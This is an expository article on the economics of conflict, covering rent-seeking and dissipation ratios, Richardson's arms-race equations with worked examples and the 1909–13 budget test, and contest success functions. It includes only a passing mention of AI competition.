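# Arms races, contests and appropriation: how much competing powers waste, and what the models predict for actors with advanced AI

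## What rivals lose by competing, and how the loss is measured

In economics, a contest is a competition in which each rival spends resources to improve its chance of winning a prize and cannot recover them, win or lose. States that arm against each other are in a contest, as are litigants, lobbyists, and firms that apply for the same government licence. Scientists and economists have built mathematical models of such rivalries since the First World War, and a central question is how much of the prize the rivals use up in competing for it. More recently, researchers have applied similar models to competition over advanced AI.

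### Why both rivals arm

Take two identical states, A and B, and a disputed oilfield worth V = 100, in billions of dollars or any other unit. No court stands above them that could enforce a promise. Each state can stay unarmed or pay 25 for an army. If both make the same choice, each gets half the field, or an even chance of the whole field, which is worth the same to a state that cares only about the average outcome. If only one state arms, it takes everything. After subtracting the cost of arms, the payoffs are:

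| | B stays unarmed | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A stays unarmed | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 75 |
| A arms | A gets 75, B gets 0 | A gets 25, B gets 25 |

If B stays unarmed, A gets 75 by arming and 50 by not arming. If B arms, A gets 25 by arming and nothing by not arming. An actor's best response is the choice that serves it best given what its rivals do, so arming is A's best response whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both arm and each ends up with 25, when each would have had 50 if neither had armed. An equilibrium is a set of choices that are all best responses to each other, and the only one here is for both to arm. Mutual disarmament is not an equilibrium because either state could gain 25 by arming alone.

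Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, names it as one of the two most influential ways to model an arms race. The other is a pair of equations by the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, in which each side's arms grow in reaction to the other's. In Richardson's model, "equilibrium" instead means that arms levels no longer change.

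A yes-or-no choice is a simplification. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) lets each rival choose any quantity of arms, G. Zero arms on both sides is still not an equilibrium, because even a small force would win nearly everything against an unarmed opponent. Each rival adds arms until one more unit costs as much as the improvement in its odds is worth. In the simplest version of the model, a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms, and each side spends a quarter of the prize's value on arms, which is the 25 in the table. If the two could agree to share the field and keep no arms, each would gain what it now spends on them. Without an enforcer, though, either side would profit from breaking the agreement while the other kept it.

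The dilemma depends on the numbers. If an army cost more than 50, neither state would want one, even against an unarmed neighbour. The table also shows only one encounter, whereas states that deal with each other year after year may find ways to punish a breach.

The 25 is a sunk cost, which an actor cannot recover once it is spent. In an ordinary auction, the losing bidders keep their money and the winner's payment goes to the seller. In a contest, the losers pay as well, and the payments buy labour, steel and engineering time that cannot then be used for anything else. An arms manufacturer receives money, but it has to use up those resources to earn it.

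### Rent, appropriation and the dissipation ratio

The oilfield in the example is a rent, meaning a gain that does not grow with the effort spent to secure it. This use of the word has little to do with what a tenant pays a landlord. In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), the economist Anne Krueger described governments that handed out licences to import industrial inputs in proportion to each firm's capacity. A factory owner with idle machines could still profit by building more, because a bigger plant brought in more licences, although the total number of licences stayed the same. Turkish exporters even shipped stones abroad, dumped them overboard and collected the export subsidy, according to Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger*.

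Appropriation is a broader idea that covers both taking what others hold or produce and guarding one's own against such taking. Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, compares it to a race that a runner can win either by running faster or by tripping the opponent. Guarding counts as appropriation because a border fort, like an invading army, produces nothing that people can eat or wear, but affects who ends up with the goods.

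To compare contests of different sizes, economists divide what the rivals spend by what they are fighting over. With n rivals whose outlays are G₁ to Gₙ, and a prize worth V:

dissipation ratio = (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ) / V

For the two states this is (25 + 25) / 100, or 0.5. The losers' spending counts in full. In *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, the legal scholar Posner (1974) imagined ten firms with equal chances of obtaining a monopoly worth $1 million, each willing to spend $100,000. The winner gets the monopoly for a tenth of its value, but the ten firms together spend the full $1 million, a ratio of 1. Posner thought the costs of seeking monopolies had largely escaped notice because most of them come from failed lobbying campaigns and unsuccessful applications for bank charters.

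Posner's assumption that firms compete until no expected profit is left implies a ratio of exactly 1. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, finds it more plausible that real rivals spend less than the prize is worth. The gap depends on the number of rivals and how strongly spending affects the outcome.

The value of a prize is often much easier to estimate than the spending on it, and writers sometimes confuse the two. Krueger put the value of rents at 7.3 per cent of India's national income in 1964, and the value of import licences alone at about 15 per cent of Turkey's gross national product in 1968. These are estimates of V, the value of the prize. She argued that people would surely compete for prizes that large, but conceded that it was difficult, perhaps impossible, to measure how intensely they did. Tollison reports the same percentages as income wasted, which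 is correct only if the competitors spent as much as the prizes were worth.

### Four kinds of loss

Even a perfectly measured dissipation ratio covers only some of the losses a contest can cause. In an example of Posner's, a burglar takes three radios from a house and drops one on the way out. Two radios have changed hands, but the third is lost, along with the hours the burglar spent on the job and the money the householder spent on locks. One could add that if burglaries become common enough, people on that street may stop buying radios, which is a further loss.

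The burglar's time and the householder's locks are resources spent on the contest, which is the numerator of the dissipation ratio. This loss occurs even without violence, since two states that never fight still pay for their armies.

Forgone production consists of goods that nobody makes because people are afraid to own them, such as radios. A worker who makes rifles is not making ploughs, but the missing ploughs are the cost of the rifles, so adding both counts one loss twice. Forgone production should be counted separately only where the contest discourages work, trade or investment beyond the resources it absorbs. This additional loss can be large. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya 2026) cites a study by Paolo Pinotti of Apulia and Basilicata, two regions in southern Italy where mafia activity suddenly intensified. Output per person there was 16 per cent lower than in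 a statistical composite of comparable regions because private investment shrank, a loss that does not appear in any budget for guns or guards.

When a contest turns violent, it destroys bridges, crops and lives. This loss is hard to isolate in the data. Skaperdas and Vaidya also report work by Efraim Benmelech and Joao Monteiro on 115 conflicts over 75 years, in which countries at war lost on average a cumulative 13 per cent of GDP in the ten years after the conflict began, and 20 per cent if it was a civil war. Such figures mix destruction with forgone production. GDP counts output, so it reflects the loss of a bridge only through the traffic that can no longer cross, and it counts a new tank as a gain.

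The last kind of loss is a lower chance that the prize survives. Suppose two salvage crews are racing to raise the same wreck, with a cargo worth 100. If both brace the hull first, each spends 25 and the cargo is certain to come up, so together they clear 100 − 50 = 50. If both skip the bracing to save time, each spends only 10, but the hull has an even chance of breaking apart, so their expected joint gain is 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30. Skipping the bracing leaves the crews worse off, even though the dissipation ratio, measured against the intact cargo, falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

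This is an expected loss, equal to the added probability of disaster times the value at stake. It differs from destruction in fighting because neither crew attacks anything and the damage may never happen. It falls on the winner as much as on the loser, and on anyone else who would have benefited from the cargo. A race to develop a hazardous technology can have the same structure, with far more bystanders.

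### Transfers and useful by-products

The two radios the burglar steals are a transfer and belong in none of these categories. He gains them and the householder loses them, so if both value them equally, the total is unchanged. The same is true of an oilfield that passes from one state to another. A transfer may be gravely unjust, but this total does not measure injustice.

For a long time, economists treated a monopolist's overcharge as a transfer from customers to the firm, and counted as a loss only the purchases that customers gave up because of the higher price. By that measure, monopoly cost the United States less than a tenth of one per cent of its national product. The economist Gordon Tullock objected that firms also spend money to secure monopolies. He later gave an example in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock 2003). A firm that can secure a monopoly profit of $100 by investing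 $99 to drive out its competitors will do so. Its books will then show a profit of only $1, although customers have paid the whole overcharge, because nearly all of it has gone into securing the monopoly. Small recorded profits are thus compatible with large waste, although they do not prove it. *The Cost of Transfers* (Tullock 1971) extended the reasoning to war, theft and government redistribution. Wherever a transfer is likely, some people will invest in getting it and others in preventing it.

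Bribes are harder to classify. Tollison counts a bribe as a transfer, because it moves money without using anything up. Posner and Krueger both pointed out that people will compete for the government posts that let them collect bribes. Krueger expected them to do so by acquiring degrees they would not otherwise want and by staying unemployed while they wait for an appointment. How much this competition uses up is an empirical question, and some economists expect very little. Tollison cites an argument by William Dougan and James Snyder that interest groups have strong reasons to turn wasteful spending into plain transfers, which would leave more for everyone involved.

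Spending can also produce something useful, in which case only part of it is lost. If a lobbyist takes a regulator out to dinner, the value of the dinner to the regulator is subtracted from the loss. Posner's larger example was air travel in the United States, where a government agency kept fares high. Airlines that could not compete on price competed on service until their costs rose to match the fares. Passengers enjoyed the better service, but it was worth less to them than it cost, or the airlines would have offered it without the regulation. The dissipation ratio defined above does not subtract these benefits. If the two states' armies, at a joint cost of 50, produced civilian inventions worth 20, the ratio would still be 0.5, but the net loss would be 30 per cent of the prize.

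Skaperdas and Vaidya reserve the term "pure conflict" for contests in which the effort benefits no third party. That excludes sport, which entertains spectators, and competition for promotion, where the extra effort often helps the employer. Military research has helped to produce computers and the internet, but Skaperdas and Vaidya doubt that such benefits justify military spending, since a government that wants civilian technology can pay for it directly.

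That reply rests on a comparison with something the government could have done instead, and every estimate of waste needs such a comparison. David Laband and John Sophocleus counted locks, insurance, police and the military as costs of seeking or protecting rents, and put the total at almost half of the American national product in 1985. Tollison objects that in a town with thieves, a lock is a sensible investment that makes the property it protects more productive. It is waste only if some feasible change would let people do without it. On his view, the true cost is the extra output that an achievable reform would bring. He suspects that this figure is low, because those who profit from the present arrangement will resist reform. By this standard, the harder a wasteful contest is to stop, the less waste is counted.

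### Where the ideas came from

Richardson, a Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War, and set them out in 1919. In 1954 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo modelled the choice between producing goods and appropriating them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas believe he was the first economist to do so, but find that this work had no discernible impact. Tullock's paper on the costs of tariffs, monopolies and theft appeared in 1967, after three journals had rejected it. Krueger, who did not know of it, developed much the same theory in 1974 and named the field "rent-seeking". Posner published the final version of his paper in 1975. In 1980 Tullock introduced the formula that most later models use to calculate the chance of winning from spending, and from 1988 Jack Hirshleifer brought the choice between production and appropriation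 back into economics.

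## Arms races as action and reaction: Richardson's equations

Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the First World War began, later wrote that great armaments lead inevitably to war, and that when one side arms, the others must arm too. As Smith recounts, Richardson cited Grey, and his equations put into mathematics what many people then took to be the cause of the war. They give the speed at which two rivals, A and B, add to their arms, x and y:

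dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is the change in A's arms per year. The term ky is A's reaction to B. If k is 0.5 and B holds 10 units, A adds 5 units a year in response. Britain followed a similar rule before the war, when it aimed for a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. The term −ax slows A's buildup, because the arms it already has are expensive to keep and its people grow tired of paying for them. Richardson called this "fatigue and expense". The constant g stands for A's grievances against B, which do not depend on anyone's arms, and it is negative if A is content. The coefficients l, b and h play the same roles for B. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, left the nations' names out of the equations because he took the motives to be common to mankind. Only the sizes of the constants differ between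 nations.

If both sides scrap all their weapons, x and y are zero and only the grievances, g and h, remain. If these are also zero, neither side rearms, a condition Richardson called "permanent peace by disarmament and satisfaction". If they are positive, both sides start rearming at once. If only B disarms, A's remaining arms make the term lx positive, so B rearms unless it is very content.

### When a race settles

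At Richardson's equilibrium both rates of change are zero, so ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Solving the pair gives:

x* = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y* = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

Whether the rivals reach the equilibrium depends on whether each round of reaction is smaller or larger than the last. Suppose A acquires one extra unit of arms and keeps it. B responds until its own fatigue stops it, which happens after l/b extra units. A's response to those is k/a times as large, so a full round of reaction turns one unit into kl/(ab) units. If ab is greater than kl, the rounds shrink and arms settle at the equilibrium. If kl is greater, the rounds grow and arms move further and further from it. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes on the model, derives the same condition from the roots of the equation λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Both roots are real. They are both negative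 exactly when ab > kl, and every disturbance then dies out.

Take two identical rivals with a = b = 2 and g = h = 3, both starting without arms. If neither reacted to the other, each would build up to 3/2 = 1.5 units and stop. With reactions, the outcome is:

| k = l | kl (ab = 4) | Each side's arms after 1 year | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1.8 | 3.24 | 2.7 | 13.0 | 15 |
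| 2.2 | 4.84 | 3.3 | 95.8 | no limit |

Raising the reaction coefficients by 80 per cent, from 1 to 1.8, multiplies each side's final arms by five, to 15 units. Of these, 13.5 exist only because the two sides react to each other. At exactly 2, each side's arms grow by 3 units a year forever, and above 2 the growth accelerates. After one year, however, it is hard to tell a race that will stop from one that will keep accelerating, because each side has 2.7 units in the first and 3.3 in the second.

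An arms race can be unstable even when neither side is hostile. If k and l stay at 2.2 but both sides are content, with g = h = −3, the equilibrium is 15 units each, and it is a tipping point. If both hold 14, their arms dwindle, but if both hold 16, their arms grow without limit. Richardson thought that much of what people condemned as aggressive intent was really defensiveness, meaning a large k or l.

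Richardson also tried a version in which each side reacts to the gap between the rival's arms and its own. In this version, arms levels always settle. The two sides in the example above would stop at 1.5 units however strongly they reacted, because the gap between identical rivals is zero. Richardson considered this version inadequate because arms races do occur, but he did not doubt that rivalry had some effect.

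### Three or more rivals

A third rival can destabilise an arms race even if any two of the rivals would settle on their own. Suppose each side has a fatigue coefficient of 2, a grievance of 3 and a reaction coefficient of 1.2. Two sides would stop at 3 / (2 − 1.2) = 3.75 units each. With three, each side reacts to two opponents, so the combined reaction coefficient is 2.4. This exceeds the fatigue coefficient of 2, so all three arm without limit. For n identical rivals to settle, the fatigue coefficient must exceed n − 1 times the reaction coefficient. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues) mistakenly gives the two-party condition for three identical rivals, which ignores each side's second opponent.

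Šiljak (1976), in *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, found the condition for stability among any number of unequal rivals. The race is stable if we can assign weights to the nations so that each one's fatigue outweighs the weighted total of the reactions its arms provoke in the others. So an alliance cannot destabilise a stable race, provided that allies react less to each other and outsiders react no more than before. Such an alliance also tends to lower everyone's arms, and it can even stabilise an unstable race. If two of the three rivals in the example stop reacting to each other, the arms settle at about 8.6 units for each ally and 11.8 for the outsider.

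The proviso about outsiders is strong, as Šiljak acknowledged. A country that sees two rivals join forces has reason to react more strongly to each of them. In the example, if the outsider's reaction to each ally rises from 1.2 to more than about 1.67, the race becomes unstable again.

Other third parties may calm both sides. Beckmann and colleagues model a peacekeeper whose involvement grows with the rivals' arms and reduces those arms. In one of their examples, two rivals that would race without limit on their own cycle endlessly between arming and disarming once the peacekeeper is involved.

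### Late reactions and limited hostility

In the original equations each side responds instantly, whereas real states need time to gather intelligence, pass budgets and build factories. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, let both the reaction and the fatigue depend on the arms of some time earlier. They proved that stability then requires both ab > kl and a delay below a certain threshold. For two identical rivals the threshold is π / (2(a + k)). In the example with a = 2, it is a little over six months if k is 1, and about five months if k is 1.8. An earlier calculation by Hill had put the threshold three times too high.

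Beyond the threshold, arms levels swing around the equilibrium instead of approaching it. Faria and Martynyuk expect lasting cycles of build-up and détente if hostility levels off as arsenals grow. If each additional missile instead raises hostility by more than the last, a small shock can set off a runaway race.

They conclude that slow reactions can make peace impossible even if both sides want it, but this is too strong, since an equilibrium can become unstable without a war. The result also depends on assuming that a state notices its own costs as late as it notices its rival's weapons. If fatigue acts at once and only the reaction to the rival is late, no delay can destabilise a race in which ab > kl. A finance ministry usually knows its own country's military budget sooner than a foreign one, so real states may fall between these two cases.

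Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova (2025), in *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability*, let the coefficients vary over time and cap hostility, which they think civil society or international organisations should control. But capping g and h cannot by itself stop a runaway race. When kl exceeds ab by a constant margin, the reaction to the rival's arms keeps growing and eventually far exceeds any fixed grievance. Arms stay bounded if the reaction levels off, as in a version by Beckmann and colleagues where the rival's aggressiveness raises the probability of escalation, which cannot exceed 1.

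### Richardson's test on the years before 1914

Richardson tested the model on the military budgets of two alliances, France with Russia and Germany with Austria-Hungary. Because nations also trade and cooperate, *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (Richardson, 1938) redefined x as "threats minus co-operation", counting trade, travel and correspondence as cooperation. In practice, Richardson subtracted a constant amount of cooperation from each alliance's budget. He also assumed that k = l and a = b because the alliances were similar in size. Adding the two equations then gives one equation for total spending, in which the yearly increase is a linear function of the total, with slope k − a.

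The budgets, in millions of pounds, were:

| | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Russia | 115.3 | 119.4 | 127.8 | 145.0 | 166.7 |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 83.9 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 93.7 | 122.3 |
| Total | 199.2 | 204.8 | 214.9 | 238.7 | 289.0 |
| Gap between the alliances | 31.4 | 34.0 | 40.7 | 51.3 | 44.4 |

The five years of data give four yearly increases, of £5.6, £10.1, £23.8 and £50.3 million. When each increase is plotted against the average of the two years' totals, the points lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of 0.73 per year. The positive slope means that k exceeds a, so the race was unstable. The line reaches zero at a total of about £195 million, and the amount by which spending exceeded that level roughly doubled every year, from £4 million to £10, £20, £44 and £94 million. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes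 Richardson's incredulity at the "marvelously good fit". He put the crossing point at £194 million and interpreted it as the level of spending that the good will between the alliances would have been just enough to offset. He wrote that the arms race began because actual spending in 1909 was higher, at £199 million.

The fit is remarkable, but it is weak evidence that the alliances were reacting to each other. Four points are very few for a line with two free constants. The supposed tipping point is also only about 2 per cent below the spending of 1909, so a small error in the budgets could move it above that year's figure. A more serious problem is that Richardson tested only the sum of his two equations. Subtracting one from the other predicts that the gap between the alliances will approach a constant level in ever smaller steps. In his data the gap widened by 2.6, then 6.7, then 10.6,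 and finally shrank by 6.9, after Germany raised its budget by two-fifths in a single year. Unequal coefficients might fit this pattern, but four yearly changes are too few to estimate them reliably.

The sum also does not show whether the alliances were reacting to each other or arming for other reasons. If each alliance had ignored the other, and its spending above some base level had grown at the same rate of 0.73 a year under pressure from its own generals and shipyards, the total would have followed the same line. Smith, following the peace researcher Nils Petter Gleditsch, calls this an identification problem, because different causes lead to the same observations. Two countries that both arm against a third would also produce similar curves.

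### What later data show

Later researchers have mostly tried to estimate each side's equation separately, using longer series. They usually test whether a rival's past spending helps to explain a country's own spending, after allowing for what the country spent the year before. They must decide whether to measure arms by budgets, shares of national output or warheads, which exchange rates to use, and how many years a reaction may take. *The econometrics of arms races* (Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou, 2000) also discusses expectations and changes in the coefficients over time. A government may arm against the forces it expects its rival to have in five years, so its spending can rise before its rival's does.

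With so many choices, a failed test may reflect the wrong exchange rate rather than a wrong theory, and a researcher can keep changing the specification until the results fit the theory. Even a clear estimate of the coefficient a can be hard to interpret. It may measure fatigue, as Richardson thought, but it may also measure how quickly a country moves towards the arsenal it wants, or how slowly its bureaucracy works.

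Smith concludes, as do most surveys he knows of, that there is only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan were long the best case. From 1962 to 1997, their military spending in constant dollars fitted a stable pattern of action and reaction better than most. The pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, around the time both countries became nuclear powers.

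A single pair of equations may not describe India and Pakistan, partly because their missile programmes may be directed at different rivals. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), Pakistan has been building missiles to deter a conventional attack by India, while India has been developing its own mainly to strengthen its deterrent against China. If so, Pakistan reacts to India, but India reacts largely to China, which the two-country model leaves out. Statistical studies of the two countries' military budgets still disagree about whether India responds to Pakistan at all.

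Beckmann and colleagues applied the equations to open hostility instead of arms. They used a database of news events to score how hostile Ethiopia and Eritrea were to each other each day before, during and after their war of 1998–2000. Each country's accumulated hostility helped to predict the other's later actions, as the reaction terms require. The fatigue terms require it to help predict the country's own later actions too, but it did not. Beckmann and colleagues took this as evidence against the model, but said it need not count against the model's original use for arms races. Hostility during the war came in bursts that matched three major campaigns, and the rainy season interrupted the fighting. The equations don't include campaigns or seasons.

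Some critics reject the idea of action and reaction altogether. The political scientist Dieter Senghaas called it "highly dubious, if not completely false", because research on the histories of individual weapons had traced the weapons to the internal demands of national arms policy. Gleditsch listed many other possible causes, including interest groups, a country's role as alliance leader, long economic upswings and the pull of new technology. These causes can operate alongside reaction, and better curve-fitting would not show how much each contributes. Researchers could learn more from a case in which a country cuts its forces for purely domestic reasons, by seeing whether its rival follows.

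### Escalation without a prize

Even if the equations fitted perfectly, they would not measure how much value an arms race destroys, because they do not include the value of the prize. In the example with k = l = 1.8, the two rivals end up with 30 units of arms in total. If each unit costs 1 and the prize is worth 100, the dissipation ratio is 0.3. If the prize is worth only 20, the same spending gives a ratio of 1.5, and the rivals together spend more than the prize is worth.

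The figures from before 1914 have the same limitation. From 1910 to 1913 the four powers together spent about £151 million more than they would have at the 1909 rate. This sum measures escalation, but to measure waste we would also need to know what the alliances stood to gain from their arms and what they would have spent if they had not been rivals.

A stable race can also be expensive. In the table of examples, the stable race that ends at 15 units a side absorbs far more than the unstable one does in its first year. How to calculate the cost depends on what x and y measure, which Richardson left open. If they are annual budgets, they can be added up directly. If they are stocks of warships, the yearly cost depends on how many ships a navy builds and how much it pays to maintain its fleet.

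The equations also have no budget limit, so in an unstable race, arms eventually exceed everything a country produces. Richardson suggested that such growth could lead to war, but Smith points out that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead. Some economists have added national income to the equations or fixed the total resources available, which keeps spending within limits but still leaves out the prize. The equations also don't include the decision to go to war, so they cannot show when an arms race would end in war.

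### Rivals who stop to think

Richardson knew that the rivals in his model did not make choices. He wrote that the equations merely describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Several researchers replied that people who do think might behave in much the same way.

For example, suppose A values its arms at (ky + g)x, so that each unit is worth more to A the more arms B has, and suppose they cost ½ax², so that each unit costs more than the last. One more unit then brings A a benefit of ky + g at a cost of ax. A's best response is to arm until the two are equal, at x = (ky + g)/a, which is also the line where A's arms stop changing in Richardson's model. If A changes its arms at a rate equal to the net gain from one more unit, ky + g − ax, the result is Richardson's first equation.

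*Nash Equilibrium Strategies for the Problem of Armament Race and Control* reached a similar result for two nations that plan over many stages and adjust to both sides' current arsenals. If their costs are quadratic, their equilibrium strategies make their arsenals follow equations with the same structure as Richardson's. One could then calculate his coefficients from the nations' costs instead of estimating them from past budgets. The economist Michael Intriligator derived similar equations in 1975 from the best strategies for fighting a nuclear war.

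These derivations give the coefficients a meaning, but they do not show that rational rivals must behave as Richardson described. In the simple case, A responds to more arms with more arms because the model assumes that each unit is worth more to A when B is stronger. Under a different assumption, A's best response can be to cut back and save the money once B is far ahead. Intriligator and Dagobert Brito later argued that some new military technologies also break the pattern, because each addition to an arsenal makes the next one more effective. Such a race may have several equilibria, and an arms-control agreement might move the rivals to a cheaper one. The leader's advantage also grows, which gives weaker actors a reason to turn to other methods, such as terrorism.

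*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011) models the choices by states that Richardson left out. In each period, two identical states decide whether to build one more unit of arms and then whether to attack. Arms accumulate, and an attack succeeds only if the attacker has a certain multiple of the defender's arms. If the states are patient and value conquest enough, both build until neither could reach that multiple by adding one unit while the other added none. If an attacker needs three times the defender's arms, the states stop at one unit each, and if it needs one and a half times, they stop at three. If equal forces are enough, they build forever without fighting. In a version where the odds of victory change gradually, they may fight at the outset if the build-up would cost too much.

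In Fearon's model, then, a race can end without any fatigue, because further arms are no longer worth buying. While it lasts, both arsenals grow in step, as they would if each state reacted automatically to the other, but each builds because it expects the other to build.

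## How spending turns into winning: contest success functions

In Fearon's model, a state with enough arms is certain to win, while Richardson's equations have no winner. In most economic models of conflict, more arms only improve a rival's chance of winning. These models use a contest success function, a formula that turns the rivals' spending into each one's chance of winning or share of the prize. The choice of formula determines how much one more unit of arms is worth, and therefore how many arms the rivals will buy.

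Most economists use an additive formula. With n rivals who spend G₁ to Gₙ, rival i's chance is:

pᵢ = f(Gᵢ) / (f(G₁) + f(G₂) + … + f(Gₙ))

The formula works like a raffle in which a rival who spends G gets f(G) tickets, where f rises with spending. If each unit of money buys one ticket, rivals who spend 100, 50 and 50 have chances of 50, 25 and 25 per cent. If nobody holds a ticket, all rivals have the same chance.

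### Ratios and differences

Tullock's formula of 1980 sets f(G) = Gᵐ. For two rivals this gives:

p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

The exponent m, called the decisiveness of the contest, measures how strongly an advantage in spending raises the chance of winning. The oilfield example at the start used m = 1. If m is 2, twice the spending buys four times as many tickets. If m is 0, spending makes no difference. As m grows without limit, the contest approaches an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender is certain to win. Economists call this formula the ratio form because only the ratio of G₁ to G₂ affects the odds.

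In many struggles the size of the lead may matter instead, as Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out. His difference form sets f(G) = e^(kG), so that:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(G₁ − G₂)))

This is a logistic curve, and k measures how strongly each unit of spending lead affects the chance of winning. The table gives the first rival's chance of winning, in per cent. In the last column k is 0.0139, which makes the difference form agree with the ratio form at m = 1 when spending is 100 against 50.

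| Spending | Ratio, m = 0.5 | Ratio, m = 1 | Ratio, m = 2 | Ratio, m = 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 against 50 | 59 | 67 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| 200 against 100 | 59 | 67 | 80 | 97 | 80 |
| 1,050 against 1,000 | 51 | 51 | 52 | 56 | 67 |
| 50 against 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 |

When the rival has 1,000, a lead of 50 adds little to the chance of winning under the ratio form, but it adds as much as before under the difference form. A rival that spends nothing is sure to lose under the ratio form if its opponent spends anything, while under the difference form it still has a 33 per cent chance of winning in this example.

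Hirshleifer thought that the ratio form suits battles under ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that stay fully effective. He preferred the difference form where the weaker side has refuges or the victor gets tired or distracted, because the loser need not lose everything. He also argued that an army gains enormously by growing from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. In the difference form, an extra unit helps most when the two sides are equal. In the ratio form it helps most earlier, at 79 units against a rival's 100 if m is 3. The argument is weaker for very decisive contests, because at m = 5 that point rises to 92, close to the rival's 100.

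According to Corchón's *The theory of contests*, a drawback of difference forms is that the odds depend on the units of measurement. A lead of 50 dollars is a lead of 5,000 cents, so switching to cents changes the odds unless k is divided by 100. k also needs adjusting for inflation, while m needs neither adjustment because it is a pure number.

The two forms can make opposite predictions about whether rivals arm at all. Suppose the two states again compete for an oilfield worth 100. In the ratio form with m = 1, each spends 25. In the difference form with k = 0.0139, an extra unit of arms never raises a state's chance by more than k/4, or 0.35 percentage points. That gain is worth at most 0.35 and the unit costs 1, so neither state arms. The dissipation ratios are 0.5 and 0, even though the two formulas give the same chances of winning when spending is 100 against 50. Peace is an equilibrium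 for two such rivals in the difference form only if kV is 4 or less. If a lead of 15 were enough for a 67 per cent chance, kV would be about 4.6 and peace would no longer be an equilibrium.

In another of Hirshleifer's examples, with k = 0.04, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side spends 66, and the second submits, spending nothing but keeping a 7 per cent chance of winning. Neither side submits under the ratio form, because the other could then win by spending almost nothing, which would give the side that submitted a reason to spend again. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* distinguishes four possible equilibria of the difference form: peace, submission, insurgency and war. Ewerhart and Sun's *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* finds that, with any number of rivals, at most one spends anything unless luck plays only a small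 part.

Most models use the ratio form, although peace and submission both occur in real conflicts. Garfinkel and Skaperdas attribute this to mathematical convenience. In several standard models, the difference form has no equilibrium in which each rival chooses a definite amount of arms, so the rivals have to randomise. This is a reason for theorists to prefer the ratio form, but not evidence that real conflicts follow it.

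### The axioms and the problem of third parties

Another way to choose a formula is to list the properties it should have and see which formulas are left. Stergios Skaperdas did this in 1996. His five axioms, as Corchón sets them out, are:

- Any rival who spends something has some chance of winning.
- A rival's chance rises with its own spending and falls with the spending of others.
- Only spending counts, so two rivals who swap budgets also swap chances.
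- In a contest among some of the rivals, the spending of those who stay out has no effect.
- If some rivals drop out, the chances of those who remain keep the same proportions to each other.

Skaperdas proved that the additive formula is the only one that satisfies all five. The ratio form follows if the odds must also stay the same when everyone multiplies their spending by the same factor. The difference form follows if the odds must instead stay the same when everyone adds the same amount to their spending. *New contest success functions* (2014) describes a family of formulas that satisfy a mixture of these two conditions.

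The last two axioms on the list make a contest between two parties independent of everyone else. This clearly holds in a raffle, where A's chances relative to B's do not change if C tears up its tickets. The assumption matters even for a model with only two rivals. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, notes that the proofs work only for three or more contestants, and that other formulas satisfy the axioms when there are just two. The axiomatic case for using the ratio form between two states therefore depends on an assumption about how they would fare if a third took part.

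The assumption fails when contestants form alliances. Suppose A has 100 units of arms, B and C have 50 each, and m = 1. If C stays out, A is twice as likely to win as B. Under the axioms, this must still be true if C takes part. But if C would rather see B win than A, it can use its 50 units to support B, which makes the two sides equally matched. The formula still works if we treat B and C as a single contestant with 100 units. Johannes Münster has extended the axioms to groups in this way, but the formula doesn't predict who will join whom.

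A third party can also change the outcome without taking sides or having any chance of winning, as in Corchón's example of a football league. Three teams play each other twice, with three points for a win and one for a draw. Team 1 always wins one match against Team 2 and draws the other, and Team 2 always beats Team 3 twice. Either Team 1 or Team 3 wins both of their matches against each other, with equal probability. If Team 3 wins them, Team 2 finishes first with seven points, Team 3 has six and Team 1 has four. If Team 1 wins them, it finishes first with ten. Teams 1 and 2 therefore each have an even chance of the title and Team 3 has none, but without Team 3 in the league, Team 1 would always win.

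*Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, reports that some tests on real contests with several parties have also rejected independence. It cites a recommendation to use data on two-party contests, which avoids the complications of coalitions. That makes estimation easier, but the results then give little support to calculations about three or more rivals who can form coalitions.

### Luck, research and the meaning of m

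The ratio form also follows from a simple model in which each rival's performance is its spending, G, multiplied by its luck, θ, and the better performance wins. A beats B if G₁θ₁ is greater than G₂θ₂, so if A spends x times as much as B, it loses only when B's luck is more than x times as good as A's.

The odds then depend on how widely luck varies. Hao Jia found that the ratio form results if the probability that θ is below any level z is exp(−αz⁻ᵐ), where α is a positive constant. The probability that B's luck is less than x times A's is then xᵐ / (1 + xᵐ), which is the ratio form. With three or more rivals, no other distribution of independent luck produces it.

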